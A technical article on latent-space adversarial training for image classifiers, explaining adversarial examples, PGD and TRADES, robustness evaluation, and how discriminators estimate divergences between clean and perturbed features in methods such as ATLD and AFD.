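# Latent-space adversarial training with discriminators

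## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the features inside a network

Latent-space adversarial training with discriminators is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. The usual remedy is to train the network on images altered in this way. These methods also work on the network's latent features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the features of altered images from those of unaltered ones. The classifier is trained to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. Two examples, both from 2021, are Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD) and Adversarial Feature Desensitization (AFD).

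### Adversarial examples and latent features

Suppose a classifier gives an image $x$ its correct class $y$. An adversarial example is a second valid image $x'$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and receives some other class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition for any measure of distance. Most work on the subject uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

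$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

An attacker with this budget may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The allowed images form the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$, which is a cube. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each colour channel has 256 brightness levels, so the attacker can shift each value by up to eight levels. The choice of distance is a convention, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

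A threat model consists of this ball and an assumption about what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients through it. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

The classifier itself splits into two parts. A feature map $f$ covers everything from the input to the last hidden layer, and a linear layer turns the features into one score, or logit, per class:

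$$z(x) = W f(x) + b, \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced ATLD in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*. They take $f$ at this last hidden layer, but note that any hidden layer would do.

The linear layer receives only $f(x)$, so a perturbation must move the features across a flat boundary between two classes to change the label. The distance from $f(x)$ to the boundary between class $y$ and class $k$ is $(z_y - z_k)/\|w_y - w_k\|_2$, where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the corresponding rows of $W$. If the features move by less than the smallest of these distances, the label stays the same, however much the pixels change. This makes the features an attractive place for a defence. Over a dataset, the features of unmodified images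 form a distribution $Q$ (the clean features), and those of adversarially modified images form a distribution $P$ (the perturbed features). $P$ depends on the attack as well as on the network.

### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem over the network's parameters $\theta$:

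$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss on one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even in this worst case. The formulation is appealing because if the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network on it.

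For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this step would be the best possible one, because it moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and returns to the ball after each:

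$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took seven steps of size 2, with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale. They then updated the weights on the resulting images as in ordinary training.

When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large $\epsilon$, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step can produce, and it showed no robustness to PGD, which takes multiple steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though later attacks cast some doubt on this.

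FGSM and PGD are pointwise attacks, which means each perturbs a single image to raise the classifier's loss on that image and its label, without using any other image in the dataset.

### TRADES

A widely used variant, TRADES, starts from a different accounting of errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that it gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. TRADES gives each part its own term:

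$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(p(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(p(x), p(x')\big) \Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes differences between the outputs for each clean image and its perturbed version. In practice, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, this penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, which is zero only when they agree. To find $x'$, the algorithm runs PGD on the penalty. It first adds a little random noise to $x$, because at $x' = x$ the penalty is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

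The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two goals. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The penalty does not use the label $y$, so the search for $x'$ does not use it either, and Zhang and colleagues note that unlabelled images could therefore be used to estimate this term.

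### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers ultimately want to know the share for which the ball contains no adversarial example. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because a better attack might have found one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) put this point at the centre of their evaluations in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Lower bounds require mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain for large networks.

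Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network against increasingly strong attacks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

How far the bound sits above the truth depends on how well the attack suits the defence. Gradient masking is the main reason for a large gap. A defence masks gradients when following them no longer leads an attacker to adversarial examples, although such examples exist. This can happen by accident, and the cross-entropy loss offers a simple case. Its gradient with respect to the input is

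$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k \nabla_x z_k.$$

When the network gives the right class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_k$ is close to 0, and so is the whole expression. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant pushes the probabilities to these extremes without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD worked poorly because the gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

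The stronger attacks in this literature each address some weakness of plain PGD:

- The C&W attack replaces the cross-entropy with a margin between logits. Carlini and Wagner's original version searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. In $\ell_\infty$ evaluations "CW" usually means PGD on the loss $\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs.
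- AutoPGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, and resumes from the best point found so far, which leaves the number of iterations as the only setting.
- AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack, the second of which uses no gradients. One of the APGD versions uses a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect. Croce and Hein proposed the set as a minimal test for new defences; it suits fixed models, and Croce and colleagues caution that it was not made for defences that run an optimisation at test time.
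- RayS needs only the predicted label. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, consider directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down, and flip the signs of blocks of pixels whenever this brings the decision boundary closer.
- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with defences that contain a step without a usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the network unchanged in the forward direction and substitute a smooth approximation of that step, often the identity function, when they compute gradients.

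Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other in part. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients in standard adversarial training.

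Chen and Gu's comparison shows the second symptom. Against a network with standard adversarial training, RayS left 54.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly classified and 20-step PGD left 51.1%, so RayS, which uses less information, was the weaker attack, as expected. Against Feature Scattering, a defence that the ATLD paper treats as a main competitor, PGD left 72.8% and RayS only 44.5%. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have wrongly ranked Feature Scattering above standard adversarial training.

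### The complaint against pointwise attacks

Qian and colleagues developed ATLD because they were dissatisfied with the perturbations used in training. They argue that pointwise attacks push images toward the classifier's current decision boundary because they use the labels and treat each image in isolation. Early in training, or whenever the boundary is poor, this would distort the structure of the data, and the classifier would learn from the distortion. In their toy dataset, PGD perturbations distort the classes. Feature Scattering, which takes account of relations between the images in a training batch, distorts them less but still does so.

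This claim comes from a method's proponents, and a toy dataset is weak evidence for it. The objection to labels does not apply to TRADES, whose perturbations don't need labels, although Qian and colleagues' illustration shows TRADES distorting the data as well. Under the min-max view, however, the inner problem is meant to push an image to the point of highest loss, because a guarantee for the ball has to cover its worst point. A perturbation with some other aim may miss that point, and a network trained on such perturbations could remain vulnerable there. Only tests with strong attacks can settle which consideration matters more.

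Qian and colleagues instead choose perturbations that move the distribution $P$ as a whole away from $Q$, and train the classifier to bring the two back together. In TRADES, if the penalty for an image falls to zero, every point in the ball around it receives the same probabilities as the image, so the predicted label cannot change. Matching distributions is a weaker condition, because the clean and perturbed features can have the same distribution even if the perturbations have swapped the features of individual images. This raises the question of whether matching the distributions protects individual inputs.

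## How a discriminator estimates the divergence between two sets of features

To bring the perturbed features $P$ closer to the clean features $Q$, a training algorithm needs to measure how far apart they are. The standard measures are integrals over the two probability densities, which are unknown for the features of a neural network. A training run supplies only samples: feature vectors, each with several hundred coordinates, from some clean images and their perturbed versions. The discriminator uses these samples to estimate the distance by learning to classify feature vectors as clean or perturbed. The better it classifies them, the further apart the two distributions must be.

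### f-divergences

Let $v = f(x)$ be a feature vector, and let $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$. An f-divergence compares them through their ratio:

$$D_\varphi(P\|Q) = \int q(v)\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right) dv.$$

The generator function $\varphi$ is convex and satisfies $\varphi(1)=0$. (Most papers call it $f$, hence the name $f$-divergence, but here $f$ already stands for the feature map.) Where the two densities agree, their ratio is 1 and the integrand is zero. The integral can't be negative because $\varphi$ is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\varphi(p/q)$ under $Q$ is at least $\varphi$ of the average ratio, which is $\varphi\left(\int p(v)\,dv\right) = \varphi(1) = 0$.

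Each choice of $\varphi$ gives a different divergence. Setting $\varphi(u) = u\log u$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\int p \log(p/q)\,dv$. Setting $\varphi(u) = \max(u-1, 0)$ gives the total variation distance (TV), $\tfrac12\int |p-q|\,dv$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event.

The KL divergence is infinite if $P$ has any probability where $Q$ has none. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) avoids this by comparing both distributions with their even mixture $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

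$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

JS is symmetric, is zero only when $P=Q$, and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that its square root is a metric. If we toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a feature vector from $P$ or $Q$, JS is the average information, in nats, that the vector provides about the result of the toss.

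### A lower bound that needs only samples

The estimation method rests on the convex conjugate of $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*(t) = \sup_u \{\, ut - \varphi(u) \,\}.$$

The line $tu - \varphi^*(t)$, as a function of $u$, is the highest line of slope $t$ that nowhere rises above the graph of $\varphi$. Under a mild continuity condition, a convex function is the upper envelope of all such lines, so that

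$$\varphi(u) = \sup_t \{\, tu - \varphi^*(t) \,\}.$$

This identity is the basis of the estimator that Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, derived. Take any function $T$ that assigns a number to each feature vector, and use $T(v)$ as the slope at $v$. The supremum is at least as large as the value at this particular slope, and therefore

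$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right) \ge T(v)\,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - \varphi^*(T(v)).$$

Multiplying by $q(v)$ and integrating gives

$$D_\varphi(P\|Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}[T(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\varphi^*(T(v))].$$

The density ratio no longer appears on the right-hand side. Both terms are expectations, so one can approximate them by averaging over samples. The inequality holds for every $T$, so one can search a class of functions for the $T$ that makes the right-hand side largest.

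Equality requires $T(v)$ to be the slope of $\varphi$ at the true density ratio, $T^*(v) = \varphi'(p(v)/q(v))$. We can check this with the KL divergence, whose conjugate is $\varphi^*(t) = e^{t-1}$ and whose best function is $T^* = 1 + \log(p/q)$. Substituting these gives $1 + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) - \mathbb{E}_Q[p/q]$, which equals the KL divergence because $\mathbb{E}_Q[p/q] = 1$.

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) gives two reasons why the bound may be lower than the divergence: the exchange of supremum and integral, and the restriction of $T$ to a limited class of functions. The lemma of Nguyen and colleagues shows that the exchange does not lower the bound if $T$ can be any measurable function. The gap therefore comes from the limited class, or from failing to find the best function in it.

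Nguyen and colleagues also worked out when the estimate converges to the true KL divergence as the sample grows. The function class must contain the true density ratio but be small enough to make estimation possible. For smooth ratios on a $d$-dimensional space, the error with $n$ samples can shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ if the smoothness index exceeds $d/2$. This condition is mild in one or two dimensions, but in the 512-unit last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-18, the density ratio would need more than 256 derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues could also find the best function by solving a convex problem, whereas training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it. The theory explains why the method can work but gives little assurance that it is accurate for deep features.

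### The optimal discriminator and its value

The discriminator in these defences comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing artificial images. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Latent-space defences put perturbed and clean features in place of the two kinds of image. Let $D(v)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $v$ comes from a perturbed image. The discriminator is trained to maximise

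$$V(D) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}[\log D(v)] + \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\log(1-D(v))].$$

Nowozin and colleagues showed that this is the variational bound for the generator function $\varphi(u) = u\log u - (u+1)\log(u+1)$, whose conjugate is $\varphi^*(t) = -\log(1-e^t)$. Setting $T = \log D$ turns the general bound into $V(D)$.

The best discriminator is easy to find directly. Written as an integral, $V$ is

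$$V(D) = \int \big[\, p(v)\log D(v) + q(v)\log(1-D(v)) \,\big]\, dv,$$

and $D$ can take a different value at each $v$, so each point is a separate problem. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(v) = \frac{p(v)}{p(v)+q(v)}.$$

The output is above one half exactly where perturbed features are denser than clean ones. To find the value of $V$ at this optimum, write $m = (p+q)/2$ for the density of the mixture, so that $D^* = p/(2m)$ and $1-D^* = q/(2m)$. Each logarithm then splits off a $-\log 2$:

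$$V(D^*) = \int p\log\frac{p}{m}\,dv + \int q\log\frac{q}{m}\,dv - 2\log 2 = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) - \ln 4.$$

Both results appeared in the original GAN paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). No discriminator can achieve a value above $V(D^*)$, so any trained discriminator gives a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{JS} \ge \tfrac12(V(D) + \ln 4)$.

The bound can be calculated from the loss that training software displays. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed features, the discriminator's average cross-entropy loss is $-V/2$, so the JS estimate is $\ln 2$ minus the loss. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which gives an estimate of zero. A discriminator that is always right with full confidence has a loss of zero, which gives the maximum estimate, $\ln 2$.

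Publications differ by a factor of two in how they define JS. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) omits the factors of one half, which doubles every value and raises the maximum to $\ln 4$. The table of divergences by Nowozin and colleagues includes the factors of one half in the definition, but lists a generator function that produces twice the defined value. All values below use the definition with the halves.

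### An example with two feature values

Suppose the feature can take only two values, $a$ and $b$. Perturbed images produce them with probabilities $P = (0.8, 0.2)$, and clean images with probabilities $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$. The best discriminator outputs $0.8/1.3 = 0.615$ for $a$ and $0.2/0.7 = 0.286$ for $b$. Its value is

$$V = 0.8\ln 0.615 + 0.2\ln 0.286 + 0.5\ln 0.385 + 0.5\ln 0.714 = -1.285.$$

Adding $\ln 4 = 1.386$ and halving gives a JS of 0.051 nats. The total variation (TV) is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$, which also determines the best discriminator's accuracy. That discriminator classifies every $a$ as perturbed and every $b$ as clean, so it is correct for 80% of perturbed features and 50% of clean ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 65%, which equals $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$.

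A JS of 0.051 is only about 7% of the maximum, although the two distributions differ by 30 percentage points in how often $a$ occurs. For small differences, JS grows roughly with the square of TV, so TV can be sizeable even when JS is small. In general, TV can be as large as $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$, which is 0.32 here.

The other rows of the table show what happens when the discriminator is not the best one.

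| Discriminator | $D(a)$ | $D(b)$ | $V$ | JS estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.615 | 0.286 | −1.285 | 0.051 | 65% |
| Too cautious | 0.55 | 0.40 | −1.316 | 0.035 | 65% |
| Stuck at one half | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 | 0 | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.749 | −0.181 | 65% |

The features are the same in every row. The discriminator that always outputs one half gives an estimate of zero, as the optimal discriminator would for two identical distributions. The overconfident discriminator gives a negative estimate, which is a correct but useless lower bound. Its accuracy is still as high as any discriminator can achieve, because accuracy depends only on whether each output is above or below one half.

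### Why a low estimate is ambiguous

The identity between the discriminator's value and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence holds only when the discriminator is optimal, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also states. A real discriminator has a fixed size and limited training, so a low estimate may mean that the features match or that the discriminator is too weak to separate them.

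*Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a weak kind of discriminator, $D(v) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top g(v))$, where $g$ is a fixed function and training adjusts only the weights $w$. The best such discriminator gives an estimate of zero if and only if $g(v)$ has the same mean under $P$ and $Q$, so it misses any difference between them that leaves this mean unchanged. This follows because the value is a concave function of $w$, and its gradient at $w=0$ is half the difference between the two means. If the means agree, the maximum is at $w=0$, where the discriminator outputs one half for every input and the estimate is zero.

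A discriminator without hidden layers compares only average features. Suppose that a one-dimensional feature is always 0 for clean images and $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability for perturbed ones. The two distributions share no values, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\ln 2$. But both have mean zero, so the best linear discriminator estimates the divergence as zero.

Gao and colleagues observed the same effect in a statistical experiment. They fitted a normal distribution to data of which 20% came from a contaminating source, choosing the mean that minimised a discriminator's JS estimate. When the discriminator had no hidden layers, the fitted mean followed the average of all the data, including the contamination, and moved without limit as the contamination moved further away. With one hidden layer, the fitted mean stayed close to the true value.

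The discriminators in latent-space defences have hidden layers. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020) used three fully connected layers in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD), and found that deeper discriminators led to better robust accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. This is consistent with the idea that shallow discriminators missed part of the gap between the two sets of features, but does not prove it.

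Even in an easy case, a network with hidden layers underestimates the divergence. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional normal distribution to a mixture of normals, using a small network with two hidden layers as the function $T$. They found by numerical integration that no normal distribution could bring the Jensen-Shannon objective below 0.1280. The network's estimate for the fitted distribution was 0.1226, which is at least 4% too low. For Jeffrey's divergence, the estimate was about 10% too low. These errors are small, but the problem had only one dimension and plenty of data.

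With finite samples, the estimate can also be too high, because a flexible discriminator can memorise which of its training vectors were clean. Its training loss then falls toward zero and the estimate rises toward $\ln 2$, even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The lower bound applies to averages over the true distributions, so the calculation should use feature vectors held out from the discriminator's training. A high estimate on these vectors is good evidence that $P$ and $Q$ differ, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that they match.

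In a defence, the features also change while the discriminator is learning, because every update to the classifier moves both $P$ and $Q$. Qian and colleagues concede that their discriminator cannot measure the divergence exactly in the first training steps, but expect it to become informative once its weights have converged. They also acknowledge that two distributions may differ even when the discriminator cannot tell them apart at all. The discriminator's failure to distinguish the features is the usual evidence that training has matched them, but it does not prove that they match.

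### The ceiling of JS and the Wasserstein distance

Even with a perfect discriminator, JS does not reflect how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are if their supports are disjoint, meaning that no feature vector can come from both. $D^*$ is then 1 on one support and 0 on the other, so $V$ is 0 and JS is $\ln 2$. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives the example of uniform distributions on two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. JS is $\ln 2$ for every non-zero $\theta$ and 0 only when the segments coincide.

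An f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the two densities and ignores where in the feature space the probability lies. Location matters for a classifier because its label changes only when a feature vector crosses a decision boundary. If an attack shifts every feature vector by a tiny amount off the surface that clean features occupy, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence can reach its maximum without any label changing. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) adds that a perfect discriminator has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which is a problem for training.

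The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, does take location into account. *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* (2020) defines it as the lowest cost of transporting one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,v')\sim\pi}\big[\|v-v'\|\big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions of $(v,v')$ in which $v$ follows $P$ and $v'$ follows $Q$. Each $\pi$ is a transport plan that specifies how much probability to move from $v$ to $v'$, and the best plan has the smallest average distance moved. For the parallel segments, the best plan moves every point straight across, so the distance is $|\theta|$. In the two-valued example, 0.3 of the probability has to move from $a$ to $b$, so the distance is 0.3 if these values lie 1 apart and 3 if they lie 10 apart, while JS is 0.051 in both cases.

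Searching over transport plans is impractical for large samples, but the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent problem that a network can approach:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}[T(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[T(v)].$$

The supremum in the Wasserstein distance is over functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so $T(v)$ and $T(v')$ differ by no more than the distance between $v$ and $v'$. For total variation, the conjugate is $\varphi^*(t)=t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and the variational bound becomes the same difference of expectations. The constraint is now on the values of $T$, which must lie between 0 and 1, rather than on how steep $T$ can be.

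Like a discriminator, a network that plays the role of $T$ gives too low an estimate if it falls short of the supremum. Limiting the size of the network's weights limits its steepness, but usually to some unknown constant other than 1. *Introduction to Machine Learning* points out that the result then approximates the Wasserstein distance only up to a multiplicative factor. Bashivan and colleagues trained one of their two versions of AFD with a Wasserstein loss.

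### A distance based on the discriminator's accuracy

The theory behind AFD uses yet another measure, the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-distance. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and used on another. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of binary classifiers $h$ that output 0 or 1. For any two of them, the exclusive-or $h(v)\oplus h'(v)$ is 1 exactly where they disagree. The set $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ contains all such disagreement functions, and the distance is

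$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{g\,\in\,\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \big|\, P[g(v)=1] - Q[g(v)=1] \,\big|.$$

The theory uses disagreements to bound the error on perturbed features. If the set is rich enough to pick out any region of feature space, the supremum is the total variation, and the distance is $2\,\mathrm{TV}$. Otherwise the distance is smaller.

Bashivan and colleagues estimate this distance as $2\,|2A-1|$, where $A$ is their discriminator's accuracy on an even mix of clean and perturbed features. Chance accuracy, $A=0.5$, gives 0, and perfect accuracy gives 2. In the two-valued example, an accuracy of 65% gives 0.6, which is twice the TV of 0.3.

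The accuracy of the best discriminator in $\mathcal{H}$ gives an upper bound on the distance only if the discriminator can represent both the original classifiers and their disagreement functions. For example, the bound fails for the one-dimensional feature that is 0 when clean and $\pm1$ when perturbed if $\mathcal{H}$ consists of single thresholds. Two thresholds, at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, disagree exactly on the interval that contains the clean value, so the distance is 2, its maximum. The best single threshold classifies all clean features and half of the perturbed ones correctly. Its accuracy of 75% gives an estimate of only 1. The discriminator therefore has to be more flexible than the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, and it also has to be well trained.

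Bashivan and colleagues also applied a single discriminator, trained on PGD perturbations with $\epsilon = 0.031$, to features from many attacks and attack strengths. This discriminator may not be the best one for the other attacks and strengths, so its accuracy may understate how far those features had moved. The standard version of AFD trains with the cross-entropy loss, which gives the JS estimate, although the theory concerns accuracy. The table above shows that two discriminators can agree on one of these measures and differ on the other.

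### The discriminator loss printed in the ATLD paper

Qian and colleagues say that ATLD estimates JS with the method of Nowozin and colleagues, but the formulas they print do not do this. For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the discriminator should maximise

$$\log D(f(x')) + \log\big(1 - D(f(x))\big).$$

The paper gives the second term as $1 - \log D(f(x))$, with the 1 outside the logarithm. The same expression appears in the main objective, in the version with class labels and throughout the derivation in the appendix, so it is not an isolated misprint.

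The correct objective can never exceed zero. In the printed objective, $-\log D$ on clean features grows without bound as the discriminator's output there approaches zero. In the two-valued example, setting $D(a)=1$ and $D(b)=e^{-c}$ gives a printed objective of $1 + 0.3c$, which is 4 for $c=10$ and 31 for $c=100$. Its supremum is 1 when $P$ and $Q$ are equal and infinite whenever they differ, so it does not measure how different they are. Apart from the constant, the printed formula is the Wasserstein dual with $T=\log D$, but without the limit on the steepness of $T$ that keeps the dual finite.

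It would also change what the discriminator learns from. Let $r$ be the raw score that the sigmoid function turns into $D$. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $r$ is $-D$, so the correct loss has the most effect on clean features that the discriminator mistakes for perturbed ones. The derivative of $-\log D$ is $-(1-D)$, which is largest in magnitude for clean features that the discriminator already classifies correctly and approaches zero for those it most confidently misclassifies.

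A second error comes earlier in the derivation, where Qian and colleagues combine the GAN objective's activation function with the conjugate for JS. In the table by Nowozin and colleagues, each divergence has its own activation function, which turns the raw score into $T$, and its own conjugate. The GAN objective pairs $T=\log D$ with $-\log(1-e^t)$. JS, which differs from the GAN objective by a constant and a factor, pairs $T=\log(2D)$ with $-\log(2-e^t)$.

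| Activation and conjugate | Term for perturbed features | Term for clean features | Best value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with GAN | $\log D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | −1.285 |
| JS with JS | $\log(2D)$ | $\log(2-2D)$ | 0.101 |
| GAN with JS, as in ATLD's text | $\log D$ | $\log(2-D)$ | 0.066 |
| ATLD's printed loss | $\log D$ | $1-\log D$ | unbounded |

The first two rows give the same JS, 0.051, once the constant and the factor of two are removed. The mixed pair gives a valid but loose lower bound, because $\log D$ cannot be positive, while the best $T$ for JS is positive wherever perturbed features are the denser of the two. With this pair, even the best discriminator gives a JS of only 0.033, and for disjoint supports it gives half the true value. The mixed pair also doesn't lead to $1-\log D$, so the printed loss does not follow from the steps before it.

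How much this error affects ATLD's results depends on the code used in the experiments. The error seems more likely to be in the write-up than in the code, because the binary cross-entropy function in standard deep-learning software computes the correct loss, and an unbounded objective would tend to make training unstable. The search for a perturbation that raises the discriminator's score is the same with either formula, because the clean term does not depend on $x'$.

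## Perturbing an input to fool the discriminator instead of the classifier

ATLD uses the discriminator both to measure the gap between clean and perturbed features and to choose its training images. Qian and colleagues look for perturbations that move the perturbed features $P$ as far as possible from the clean features $Q$, and call the resulting images latent manifold adversarial examples (LMAEs). An LMAE is still an image within $\epsilon$ of a clean one; only the goal of the perturbation is defined in the latent space. It raises the discriminator's score, which makes the perturbed features easier to recognise, so it "fools" the discriminator only in a loose sense. The classifier then has to learn to remove the difference between clean and perturbed features.

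### The farthest reachable distribution

Think of an attack as a rule $a$ that assigns to each image $x$ a perturbed image $a(x)$ in the ball around it, and let $P_a$ be the distribution of the features $f(a(x))$ over the dataset. The distributions that an attacker can reach form the set

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\, P_a : \|a(x)-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } x \,\}.$$

ATLD aims for the member of this set with the largest divergence from the clean features:

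$$P^* = \arg\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

Both $\mathcal{P}$ and $Q$ depend on the feature map $f$, so $P^*$ changes whenever training updates the classifier.

Moving one image's features to a point $v$ may raise the divergence a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many clean features and how many other perturbed features are near $v$. An exact search would therefore have to choose the perturbations for the whole dataset jointly.

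### One maximisation per image

The discriminator removes this coupling. Replacing JS with the discriminator's objective, and leaving out constants, turns the problem into

$$\max_a \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(f(a(x)))] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(f(x)))].$$

Suppose that $D$ is fixed. The second term contains only clean images, so the attack cannot affect it. In the first term, each $a(x)$ appears only in the contribution of its own image, and the constraint on it involves no other image. An average of terms that one can choose independently is largest when each term is largest:

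$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(f(a(x)))] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \log D(f(x'))\Big].$$

The LMAE for $x$ is therefore the image $x'$ in the ball that maximises $\log D(f(x'))$. (The appendix to the ATLD paper writes the outer maximisation over $Q$, which no attack can change; it evidently means $P$.)

The attack on the distribution is computed separately for each image. It has the same form as the inner problem of standard adversarial training, but it uses $\log D$ instead of the classification loss and needs no label. Qian and colleagues stress that LMAEs use global information about the data. They do so only through the discriminator's weights, which are learned from the features of the whole dataset, since the search for each perturbation uses a single image.

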